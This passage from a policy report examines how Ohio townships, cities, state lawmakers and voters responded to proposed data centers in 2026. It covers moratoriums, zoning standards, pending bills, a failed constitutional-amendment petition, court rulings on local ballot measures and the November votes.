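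The planners recommended approving the rest with changes. Their comments on data centers are mostly about appearance and do not mention noise, the neighbors' main complaint. The draft may have covered noise elsewhere. No final vote is known, so it is unclear what rules applied when the moratorium was due to end in early June 2026.

### Maumee's repeal and Waterville Township's committee

Maumee ended its 12-month moratorium after less than three months. The city reportedly made data centers a conditional use in its manufacturing districts, according to *Ohio Moratoria*. A quick change was easier in Maumee because it already had manufacturing districts where data centers could go.

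Waterville Township was considering the harder question of what conditions to set for data centers on farmland. It appointed a study committee, which was due to report in summer 2026. No published findings are known. Neighboring Providence Township had planned to follow the committee's recommendations, so a delay in Waterville could hold up both townships.

Waterville Township's moratorium expires on December 17, 2026. If each step of a zoning amendment took the full time state law allows, the township would have needed a formal proposal by July 20 to have new rules in force by then. A committee that reported in late summer would have missed that date.

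### Liberty Township's public vote on each project

Liberty Township's zoning commission approved a change on June 15, according to *Liberty Township Zoning Commission advances data center restrictions to trustees* (Knobel, 2026). The trustees adopted it 3-0 on July 21, and it took effect on August 21, 67 days after the commission's vote.

The change sends every proposed data center through the township's planned unit development process, which requires a public hearing and a vote by the trustees. Suppose that a developer wants to build a 100 MW data center there:

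1. Before August 21, the project would have needed approval from the board of zoning appeals or, in some cases, no special approval at all.
2. Now the developer has to present a plan at a public hearing.
3. The three elected trustees then approve or reject it, and they can attach conditions to an approval.

Liberty Township's board president, Todd Minniear, said he would need answers about energy costs, water use and noise before voting for a project. He did not know of any proposals in the township, but a data center was under construction in nearby Trenton, according to WOSU's *Liberty Township residents will get to weigh in on future data centers* (2026).

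Minniear said the trustees chose a permanent change because moratoriums expire and the trustees doubted that the issues around data centers would be settled within 12 months. The change was also easier to write than a full set of standards, because it relies on an existing process and doesn't require the trustees to choose a decibel limit. But developers can't tell in advance what will satisfy the trustees, and a rejection not based on a written standard may be harder to defend in court.

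### What the new rules require

Many of the drafts make data centers a conditional use and set standards that each one must meet. Findlay, a city in northwest Ohio, proposed this after adopting a 12-month moratorium in April. The city's *Proposed Data Center Zoning Ordinance* tells residents that Ohio cities cannot simply refuse one type of business and that, without standards, future proposals would be unregulated.

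A draft from the Village of McDonald (2026), in Trumbull County, would require sound studies before and after a data center is built. The developer would submit the first with its permit application and recommend materials or equipment to meet the village's noise limits. The second would have to be completed before the building could open. A board-certified noise engineer would conduct both studies, and an engineer chosen by the village would review them.

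The second study might come too early, though. A data center often opens with only some of its servers installed, so its cooling fans may not yet be running at full speed. The draft allows the village to request another study later, which could catch noise that increases as the building fills. If that study found a violation, the owner or occupant would have to fix it promptly.

**Setbacks.** Greenfield Township (2026) held a hearing in June on making data centers a conditional use in its industrial district. Its draft calls for 1,000 feet between a data center and any property line next to a home. The effect of that distance depends on how many sides of the site have homes:

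- A square site of 100 acres is about 2,087 feet on each side. With homes on one side, the developer loses 1,000 feet of depth and still has about 52 acres to build on.
- With homes on all four sides, the developer loses 2,000 feet in each direction. The remaining square is 87 feet across, about a sixth of an acre.
- A square site of 200 acres with homes on all four sides would still leave about 21 acres.

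A large setback can therefore exclude data centers from a smaller site almost as completely as a ban. It may also favor the largest developers, who can afford to buy land they won't build on.

Standards for water and power are harder to write because a township does not control the electric grid and often doesn't run the water system. It can still ask a developer how much water and power the project will need. In June, Cuyahoga County released a guide to help communities with those questions, covering energy demand, water use, land use and economic development. County Executive Chris Ronayne said the county owed it to residents to "stop bad deals before they start." The guide is mainly for cities and villages, since the county has only two townships.

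Nondisclosure agreements make such questions harder to ask in public. Molly Bryden, a researcher at the progressive think tank Policy Matters Ohio, told WOSU that many Ohio governments had signed them and that the secrecy had left residents feeling excluded. She considered Liberty Township an exception because its process ends with a public hearing and vote.

**Closure.** A decommissioning bond guarantees money to clear a site if the owner closes the data center and does not pay for the work. Officials in Swancreek and Athens townships had raised the issue, but no Ohio township is known to have adopted a bond requirement for data centers.

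### How Pierce Township moved toward a ban

Pierce Township's land use committee and staff were already studying data centers when the trustees adopted the moratorium, according to the township's resolution. The trustees' first extension moved the end date from October 2026 to February 2027.

Crane then presented its idea for a data center on 300 acres beside the closed Beckjord power plant. Its representative said the company was considering trails, a playground or a dog park for the community. A week later, the trustees extended the moratorium again, to May 31, 2027. Their chair, Allen Freeman, told a packed room, "We are not considering a data center." He added that the extra time would let the township hear from residents and adjust its zoning, WVXU reported.

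Most residents who spoke supported the extension. Chris Wood, who lives next to the proposed site, expected to lose the quiet that had attracted him to the area. But Scott Lyons suggested putting development on the old power plant site, and Mark Williams argued that hospitals and infrastructure would depend on data centers. Crane had not submitted a formal application.

On November 18 the trustees asked the zoning commission to write a ban on data centers and nuclear power. Halloran reported that they cited residents' opposition and said the township's land was unsuitable for either. The ban may not cover smaller data centers, since Harasimowicz (2026), in *Pierce Township Trustees ask zoning commission to look into code changes*, describes a prohibition on "large-scale" ones.

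The vote did not change the zoning, which still needs a formal amendment. If every step takes the maximum time, the formal proposal has to be ready by January 1, 2027, for the ban to take effect before the moratorium ends.

### Leaving data centers out of the zoning

Some townships with no known moratorium tried to prohibit data centers. In March 2026, the zoning commission of Leroy Township, in Lake County, scheduled a hearing on adding data centers to its list of prohibited uses. The entry proposed in *Leroy Twp Zoning Commission proposed text amendments March 2026* (2026) reads only "Data Centers".

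The zoning commission of St. Albans Township, near New Albany, recommended removing data centers from the conditional uses in the general business district, but said it was not "banning" them, according to its minutes (St. Albans Township, 2026). The Licking County Planning Commission's *Staff Report* (2026) pointed out that the change eliminates data centers from the zoning resolution, and recommended approval on the condition that the township put its reasons on the public record.

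The planners' description is more accurate. Without a rezoning or some other exception, a developer could only argue that a data center belongs in an existing category, such as a warehouse. According to the LUC Regional Planning Commission's *Staff Report* (2026), planners reviewing new definitions for a different Liberty Township, in Union County, suggested prohibiting any use the zoning does not define. That would make it harder to argue that a data center is a warehouse.

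On May 4, two months after adopting a moratorium, Urbana's city council began to reverse earlier zoning changes that had made data centers easier to build. Residents were concerned about Cedar Bog, a wetland that depends on a steady supply of water and lies about a mile and a half from the proposed site, according to WYSO's *Urbana begins walking back zoning changes that permitted data centers* (2026).

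### County zoning and the late adopters

Butler County's six-month moratorium, which covers the six townships under county zoning, is due to expire in mid-December 2026. When the commissioners approved it in June, Don Dixon said he was not against data centers in general but wanted to know whether the county had enough water and sewer capacity and who would pay for the electricity, WYSU reported. Warren County's commissioners are also studying how other communities regulate data centers, according to Bauer. On December 1, they kept their moratorium in place.

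St. Clair Township, also in Butler County, first faced the issue when the city of Trenton tried to annex land for a hyperscale data center. In August its trustees and those of neighboring Madison Township opposed the annexation, but the county commissioners had the final decision, according to WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026). On November 10, a week after Trenton's voters rejected large data centers, two zoning boards moved to block them in St. Clair, according to Shakur (2026), in *Saint Clair Township moves to block data centers*. Elected officials would still have to adopt any permanent change.

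Warren Township, in Trumbull County, adopted a six-month moratorium by a 3-0 vote on November 24. Trustee Ed Anthony said nobody had asked to build a data center there. The concern was the former Copperweld Steel property, which lies 65% in Warren Township and 35% in Champion Township. The two townships want matching rules for it, the Tribune Chronicle reported.

Matching rules would keep a developer from choosing the more lenient side of the site, but Champion's moratorium lasts only three months, so it will end about three months before Warren's unless the trustees extend it. Warren's zoning commission was due to discuss data centers on December 7.

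### Planning tool or first step toward a ban?

Trustees usually described their moratoriums as time to plan. In their *Letter to the Community*, the trustees of Jackson Township, near Columbus, said they were not yet prepared to make permanent decisions. Critics saw moratoriums as a way to keep data centers out. Pierce and Montgomery townships are the best evidence for that view. Montgomery trustee John Keim first proposed a permanent ban and still preferred one after the board settled on a two-year moratorium, according to Ashland Source.

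Hubbard Township's zoning commission originally wanted a ban. Trustee Jason Tedrow said in July that the township could not impose one, so he contacted its lawyer and the trustees adopted a one-year moratorium. A Massachusetts developer had approached the trustees about land once intended for a landfill. Tedrow opposed data centers but said the choice would be up to residents, according to The Vindicator's *Hubbard officials discuss potential data center* (2026).

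Hubbard Township's zoning commission then drafted a new article on data centers and their accessory uses and scheduled a hearing for September 15, according to the township's *Public Hearing Notice* (2026). The draft probably allows data centers under some conditions, since a township that banned them would have little need for rules on their accessory uses.

So far, the evidence supports the trustees' account. Jerome, Vienna, Weathersfield and Hubbard all worked on rules during their moratoriums, and Maumee replaced its moratorium with case-by-case review. A township that wants to exclude data centers can propose a ban without a moratorium, as Leroy did. But planning was slow, and repeatedly extending a moratorium without adopting rules has much the same effect on developers as a ban. Bryden told WOSU that moratoriums can help local governments revisit their zoning, but are ineffective in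 the long term unless officials make a serious effort to do so.

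## How did state lawmakers and voters respond?

By late November 2026, Ohio lawmakers had heard 20 hours of testimony on data centers but had not passed a law to regulate them. On November 3, voters in all 18 communities with data center questions on the ballot chose to restrict data centers or keep them out. The best-documented votes were in cities and villages, whose residents can put more kinds of questions on the ballot than township residents can.

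### The Joint Data Center Committee

In May 2026, the month Painesville Township adopted its moratorium, Representative Adam Holmes and Senator Brian Chavez, both Republicans, announced a joint committee to study data centers. The two co-chair the committee and also lead the energy committees in their chambers, according to the Ohio House's *Holmes, Chavez Announce Joint Data Center Committee* (2026). The joint committee had six Republicans and two Democrats, and its first meeting was set for May 27, according to Downs's *Bipartisan Committee to Study Ohio Data Centers* (2026).

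Republican senators' staff treated the opposition as a partisan campaign. The day lawmakers announced the committee, Fortney (2026) wrote on the Senate's website, in *General Assembly Announces New Committee on Data Centers*, that "the left" was politicizing data centers and that coastal liberal groups were paying for it. At the June 1 hearing, Chavez asked one witness whether anyone had paid for his testimony. WYSU reported that Austin Baurichter, an attorney with the anti-data center group Conserve Ohio, told the committee, "We are not radicals backed by foreign interests."

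National groups such as Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for moratoriums, support the opposition. But Conserve Ohio used only volunteers to collect signatures for its constitutional amendment and fell far short of the number required, which suggests that the effort was not a well-funded national campaign.

Much of the testimony was about who should pay for electricity. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said the industry would pay for what it used, but left it to lawmakers to decide how. Chavez called dividing the costs "a very difficult calculus," according to News From The States. Willis, the state's consumer advocate, spoke for residential customers on the first day (*Testimony Regarding Ohio Consumer Impacts of Data Center Growth*, 2026).

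Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft testified on June 4. Committee members questioned them for hours and still had unanswered questions, according to WYSU's *Questions left unanswered after big tech hearing on data centers in Ohio* (2026). Google's Liz Schwab said local governments had "all the local control and authority" over whether a project goes ahead. That is roughly true of cities but much less true of townships, which may have no zoning and can lose a site through annexation.

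The Ohio Mayors Alliance, which represents the state's 30 largest cities, defended local control at the same hearing (McCarthy, 2026, *Select Joint Committee on Data Centers*). A week later The Buckeye Institute (2026) criticized deals that hide tax and land arrangements from taxpayers, though it wanted Ohio to keep building data centers. The hearings took 20 hours in all (Fortney, 2026, *Ohio's Joint Data Center Committee Holds 20 Hours of Testimony*).

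### House Bill 646, from study to regulation

House Bill 646 began in January 2026 as a plan for a 13-member commission to study data centers. Its sponsor, Representative Gary Click, said data center operators supported the bill because they expected a chance to make their case to the public, according to Signal Akron's *Ohio House panel advances bill to study data center regulation*. The House passed it 97-0 on March 18 with the Ohio Township Association's support, according to the association's *House Bill 646*.

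The commission would have had six months to report on subjects such as water, noise, farmland and electricity prices. It would also have examined reports of foreign propaganda against data centers and suggested best practices for local governments. Lawmakers dropped the commission once they had the joint committee. In June, after the hearings, they rewrote the bill to regulate data centers directly, according to Ellen Essman of Ohio State University Extension.

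| Subject | What the June version would do |
|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Require data centers with a maximum demand of 250 MW or more to offset the power they take from the grid |
| Electricity prices | Create a separate rate class and make data centers pay all the direct costs of their service |
| Water | Require yearly reports on water use and quarterly reports on water quality |
| Local property tax | Limit abatements to 50% and require a bond or other security from the developer |
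| State sales tax | Replace the 100% break with a 50% break for new projects |
| Nondisclosure agreements | Prevent an agreement from keeping public records secret |

The 250 MW threshold is high enough that the $1.6 billion campus a developer proposed in Cleveland, which would need 150 MW, would not have to supply its own power. The limit on abatements would affect more projects. Perry Village's proposed abatement of 75% for 15 years would be well above it.

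None of these provisions sets a noise limit or a setback, so townships would still have to write those rules. The bill would also require electric utilities to submit a data center tariff to state regulators, according to WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers take up sweeping data center regulations bill*. That requirement could extend AEP Ohio's tariff approach to the FirstEnergy utilities that serve most of Northeast Ohio.

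Senators from both parties criticized the bill. Senator DeMora, a Democrat, complained that it "does nothing" to stop nondisclosure agreements. Senator Jerry Cirino, a Republican, worried that it might discourage data center companies from negotiating with local governments. Cathy Cowan Becker of Save Ohio Parks liked many of its provisions but wanted data centers to get at least some of their energy from carbon-free sources, according to Route Fifty's *Ohio lawmakers introduce sweeping new data center legislation* (2026).

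A dispute over the sales tax break stopped the bill. Governor Mike DeWine had frozen the break in May, so a 50% break would have restored half of an incentive that some lawmakers wanted to end. A Senate committee approved the bill along party lines, but it became clear that the House would not accept the Senate's changes, according to the Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What’s Next at the Statehouse*. The effort collapsed late on June 10, according to Donaldson (2026), in *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws*. WCPO reported that the Senate had "informally passed" the bill that day, a term that means senators postponed the vote. The bill went back to committee, and lawmakers left until November.

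### What lawmakers did in November

The legislature returned after the election for a lame duck session, the last weeks before newly elected members take office. Bills that do not pass by the end of the session expire.

Both Republican leaders were open to a deal. Senate President Rob McColley said everything lawmakers had discussed before was "up for discussion now." House Speaker Matt Huffman called House Bill 646 a good bill that needed more work, according to The Highland County Press' *Will Ohio lawmakers pass data center legislation during lame duck?*. But on November 24, lawmakers were still debating whether to end the tax break, according to *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers* (Donaldson, 2026).

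A competing proposal, Senate Bill 374, had its first hearing on November 17. The bill, sponsored by Republican Bill Blessing and Democrat Kent Smith, would stop new sales tax awards starting October 1, 2027. Blessing thought lobbying by business and labor might stall the debate again, but he expected reform eventually.

Even that bill would not change the largest existing incentives. Amazon, Meta and Google have contracts that give them the sales tax break on any data center they build in Ohio until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058, respectively, Donaldson reported, citing state documents that the Statehouse News Bureau obtained. Smith has called for the state to recover some of the money already awarded.

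Governor-elect Amy Acton, a Democrat, supports a "conditional moratorium" on new data centers. Developers would have to cover their own costs, hire union labor and build on former industrial sites instead of farmland. A township's moratorium, by contrast, stops a project regardless of what the developer offers. Acton would need the legislature's help to carry out much of her plan.

### Could the state override local restrictions?

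By November 24, no bill to override local data center moratoriums had become law. House Bill 646 would limit local tax abatements, but its main provisions would not cancel a moratorium or change township zoning. Huffman said the bill protects "the local groups."

Three other bills could weaken data center rules at the state level. Stein (2026) warned in *Voters want data center regulation*, a statement from the think tank Policy Matters Ohio, that House Bills 11, 775 and 1024 would in effect let legislative leaders veto rules written by state agencies. If so, lawmakers could pass a data center law and then block the Acton administration's rules for carrying it out. The bills concern state agencies, so they would not directly affect township zoning.

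A bill from August would instead require a local vote before a community could approve a data center, and would bar officials from signing nondisclosure agreements with developers. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association objected in *OMA Warns Latest Data Center Bill Sets Risky Precedent* (2026) that the state should not create a special approval process for one industry.

BG Independent Media's commentary *Ohio General Assembly members propose sweeping bill to regulate data center development* predicted that the bill's mandatory votes would amount to a near-total ban and could cost Ohio's economy tens of billions of dollars. The November results make the prediction of a near-total ban more plausible. The cost is harder to judge because it depends on how many projects would have gone ahead without the votes.

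Several other bills were also pending:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 706 | One Republican, one Democrat | Require contracts of at least 12 years with utilities and stop them from shifting data center costs to other customers |
| House Bill 710 | Two Republicans | End state and local incentives for new data centers and restrict building on prime farmland and public land |
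| House Bill 784 | Two Democrats | Require monthly and annual water reports and prohibit some nondisclosure agreements |
| Senate Bill 381 | One Democrat | Require state approval before a large data center connects to the grid |

House Bill 710 would allow a data center on prime farmland only if the owner sold voluntarily and the county commissioners authorized construction, according to *H.B. 710 Bill Analysis* (Fleeson, Little and Glass, 2026). One of the bill's sponsors, Heidi Workman, sat on the joint committee, so at least one Republican member favored tighter limits than those in House Bill 646.

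### Nondisclosure agreements and House Bill 695

House Bill 695 would prohibit county commissioners, township trustees, and village mayors and council members from knowingly signing agreements that stop them from discussing their official duties. The bill would void any such agreement, and an official who signed one could face a civil fine of up to $1,000, according to *What to do about data centers?* (Hall, 2026).

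In Brown County, east of Cincinnati, for example, a nondisclosure agreement kept officials silent about a data center project for months, so residents had little chance to object. A data center proposal in Mount Orab, a village in the county, became a prominent dispute.

The bill's sponsors are both Republicans from southern and central Ohio. One of them, Brian Stewart, lives in Ashville, where EdgeConneX plans to build. Stewart said that in 11 years as a local official he had never signed a nondisclosure agreement, and that "secrecy breeds distrust amongst the taxpayers."

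House Bill 646 is weaker. It would let residents obtain an agreement through a public records request, but officials could still sign one, and a resident would need to suspect that it existed to ask for it. Under House Bill 695, officials would be free to answer questions from the start. Landowners could still sign agreements with developers, though, so a company could keep buying options on farmland in secret.

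Speaker Huffman has said local officials should not be allowed to sign these agreements for data centers. Despite that support, House Bill 695 had not passed. It had its third hearing in a House committee on June 3, a week before the legislature left for the summer.

### The proposed constitutional amendment

Residents of Brown and Adams counties led a campaign to amend the Ohio Constitution to ban the construction of data centers with a peak monthly load above 25 MW. Because a megawatt is a rate, the limit would apply to the highest demand reached during the month, though some news reports describe it as 25 MW "a month." The ban probably would not affect data centers already open or under construction.

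On April 2, the Ohio Ballot Board voted unanimously to treat the amendment as a single issue. Splitting it would have at least doubled the number of signatures the campaign needed, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). The campaign then had about three months to collect 413,487 valid signatures, with support from at least 44 of Ohio's 88 counties, to reach the November ballot.

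| Date in 2026 | Signatures collected | Share of the number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | About 27,000 | 6.5% |
| June 18 | More than 70,000 | 17% |
| Late June | 76,626 | 18.5% |

The May figure comes from The VW Independent's *Data center ballot issue falling short* (2026), and the last figure comes from TribToday's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). Conserve Ohio, the group running the campaign, did not submit the petitions and now hopes to reach the ballot in 2027. The signatures remain valid because the group never submitted them, according to Henry in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*.

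The campaign had more than 1,000 volunteers but no paid signature gatherers. Statewide petition campaigns typically cost $2 million to $3 million, mostly for professionals to collect signatures. A rough calculation suggests that volunteers alone could come close in 2027:

- Between mid-May and June 18, the campaign collected about 43,000 signatures in five weeks, or 8,600 a week.
- Some signatures will be invalid. In a local petition in Trenton, about three-quarters were valid. At that rate, the campaign would need about 550,000 signatures to have 413,487 valid ones.
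- It still had about 473,000 to collect in late June, which would take 55 weeks at 8,600 a week. That is slightly too long for a deadline of early July 2027.

The target will also change, because for 2027 it will be 10% of the votes cast for governor in November 2026. Publicity from the local votes could help the campaign recruit volunteers, but winter weather could slow them down.

Conserve Ohio has also asked lawmakers to pass a 12-month statewide moratorium before the end of the year. For township residents, a state law or constitutional amendment would have an advantage over local zoning, since a developer could not avoid it by having a site annexed.

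### The court rulings on local petitions

While the statewide campaign stalled, residents in several cities and villages tried to put data center questions on local ballots. Some local officials rejected the petitions, and residents asked the Ohio Supreme Court to overrule them. In August and September the court sided with petitioners in Ashville, Trenton and Sidney but blocked a measure in Wilmington.

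In April, Ashville's village council approved preliminary terms with EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas power plant, and exempted the project from the village's moratorium. Residents collected enough signatures for a referendum to repeal the decision. The village's fiscal officer refused to forward the petition because the council had passed the resolution as an emergency measure, which voters cannot repeal by referendum.

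The court ruled in August that the council had not given a specific reason for an emergency. The council had repeated the state law's general wording about public peace, health and safety, and said the project should not be "unnecessarily delayed." But an ordinary resolution takes effect in 30 days, and the council had not explained why waiting that long would harm the project, according to Court News Ohio.

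The ruling did not guarantee a vote, because the county board of elections could still decide that the resolution was an administrative action, which carries out existing policy and is not open to a referendum. It is unclear what the board decided. The ruling may also affect councils that adopt moratoriums as emergency measures, as Commercial Point did, because a vague emergency clause could leave the moratorium open to a referendum.

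**Trenton.** Five residents of this small city in Butler County proposed a charter amendment to prohibit data centers above 25 MW. They submitted more than 450 signatures, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026), and the board of elections found that 336 were valid. Whether that was enough depended on the meaning of "electors," since the city charter required signatures from 10% of them:

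- The city council counted everyone registered to vote. Ten percent of 8,197 is 820, so the petition failed.
- The residents counted the people who had voted in the last city election, in November 2025. Ten percent of 1,277 is 128, so they had more than twice as many signatures as they needed.

The council rejected the petition in early August, according to WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026). About a month later, the court unanimously agreed with the residents. One section of the Ohio Constitution requires signatures from 10% of a city's electors, and a later section bases that percentage on the "total vote cast" in the last general municipal election. The court had read the two sections together since a 1996 case. In 2015 it ruled that a city cannot use home rule to set a higher threshold, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place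 Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

This rule makes petitions easiest in places where few people vote. Only 16% of Trenton's registered voters took part in the 2025 election, so 128 people, fewer than 2% of those registered, could put an amendment on the ballot.

The constitution required a vote between 60 and 120 days after the council passed an ordinance, but the vote did not have to be on November 3. To make that date, the council had to act by Friday, September 4, 60 days before the election, and it was due to meet the day before. In a letter delivered to the meeting, the county prosecutor's office told the council it could still act that night or on Friday. The council voted to put the question on the November ballot, according to WCPO's *Trenton passes data center ban to november ballot for voters to decide*.

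Residents of Sidney, a city north of Dayton, submitted 561 signatures in July for a charter amendment that would let voters recall local officials. The city clerk rejected the petition because the residents had not filed a certified copy of the proposal before collecting signatures. The court ruled that this requirement applies to petitions for ordinary city laws and referendums, but not to charter amendments, Hall reported. Another petition in Sidney would limit data centers directly.

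In September, the Ohio Supreme Court blocked a ballot measure to restrict data centers in Wilmington, a city northeast of Cincinnati. Residents promised to try again, according to *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure* (Shakur, 2026). A separate question about rezoning land for data centers was on the November ballot.

These cases were about who gets to vote, and the court did not rule on whether a city may ban data centers. A developer could still challenge a ban after voters approve it.

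### What township residents can petition for

The Ohio Constitution lets residents amend a city's charter, which works like a local constitution, by petition. Townships have no charters and get their powers from state statutes, which residents cannot change in a local vote, so township residents cannot do what Trenton's residents did.

Township residents do have a narrower right under chapter 519, the state's township zoning law. When trustees adopt a zoning amendment, voters have 30 days to petition for a referendum. If enough of them sign, the amendment takes effect only if a majority votes for it. Residents can use this to stop trustees from rezoning a farm for a data center, but they cannot write a ban of their own. To get one, they have to persuade the trustees to adopt it or elect different trustees.

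Supporters of data centers can use referendums too. If Pierce Township's trustees adopt the permanent ban they have requested, landowners who hope to sell to a developer could petition for a vote on it. But most moratoriums are separate resolutions rather than zoning amendments, so this kind of referendum probably does not apply to them.

A township without zoning has no zoning rules to amend, so its residents vote on zoning only when the trustees first propose it.

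### The local votes of November 3

In September, Hall counted at least 19 communities due to vote on data centers. Eighteen voted, on a total of 21 questions, and data center opponents won every one, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). There were more questions than communities probably because Wilmington had four.

| Place | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
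| Trenton | Limit new data centers to 25 MW | 80% in favor |
| Upper Sandusky | Ban data centers in the city | Nearly 77% in favor |
| Piqua | Ban data centers in the city | About two-thirds in favor |
| Perry Village | Require a bond from data centers that accept tax incentives | More than 87% in favor |
| Wilmington | Rezone four parcels for data centers | About 80% against |

Nine communities, including Trenton and the northeastern city of Conneaut, adopted measures modeled on the statewide amendment. The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026) counts ten bans. The counts may differ because the outlets classified a ban with no 25 MW threshold differently.

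Perry Village's vote matters most to Painesville Township, because the village's proposed data center campus is only a few miles away. The measure requires a data center that takes tax incentives to guarantee the local tax revenue it has promised, but it does not block the project. The guarantee would protect the village and its schools if the campus is smaller than planned. Posting a bond as the guarantee might also make a developer more careful about how much it promises. It is unclear how the requirement would apply to the sale agreements and abatement already under discussion.

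The vote in Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people in northwest Ohio, seems to have ended Smartland Energy's plan for a 150 MW gas plant that would sell electricity to a data center on the 100 acres next door. A state certificate can override local permits for a plant that size but not for the data center, so the ban took away the plant's intended customer. Two days after the election, the company said it respected the outcome and would take time to reflect.

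Piqua's voters also recalled the mayor, the vice mayor and another commissioner, who had approved a Meta data center a year earlier, The VW Independent reported. The recall may influence officials elsewhere more than the bans do, at least in cities where voters can recall them.

Trenton's 80-20 vote for the Issue 17 amendment left open what would happen to a data center that Prologis was already building, according to Knobel (2026), in *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*. Blankenship, one of the petitioners, had said in July that the amendment would not stop the project. City leaders were considering the question again two days after the vote, according to Shakur (2026), in *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger*. If Prologis already held its permits, it would have a strong claim to a vested right.

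*Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reports that the vote blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center. That leaves the decision about the land to governments outside the city. Zoning boards in neighboring St. Clair Township moved to block data centers a week after the vote.

These 18 places are not representative of Ohio. Many voted because residents were angry enough to organize a petition, often against a particular project. A statewide vote would include people who live far from any proposed data center, and the industry would probably spend heavily on it. Still, margins of 60 points in several places suggest that opposition went well beyond the organizers.

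The pattern was similar in other states. Of 47 local measures to restrict data centers nationwide, at least 44 went against the industry. The only place known to have welcomed a data center was Harwood, North Dakota, which has 940 people.

### Polls and party lines

A Gallup poll found that 7 in 10 Americans oppose building data centers in their neighborhood, News From The States reported. That is close to the results in Upper Sandusky and Piqua. But people who oppose a data center nearby may not support a ban, and some in Perry Village objected only to the proposed site. The poll was also national, so it is weak evidence of how Ohioans would vote on the 25 MW amendment.

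Legislators in both parties are concerned about data centers. The House voted unanimously for the original study commission, and Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored the bills to protect electricity customers and end the sales tax break. WYSU quoted Democrat Tristan Rader, a sponsor of the electricity bill, praising AEP Ohio's tariff as a model that was already working.

The disagreements are mostly about how far to go, and they divide Republicans too. Senate Republicans supported a 50% tax break in June, but members of the Republican-led House refused to extend it. Republican Vivek Ramaswamy, who lost the governor's race to Acton, had said in the spring that Ohio could both develop its economy and protect its farmland.
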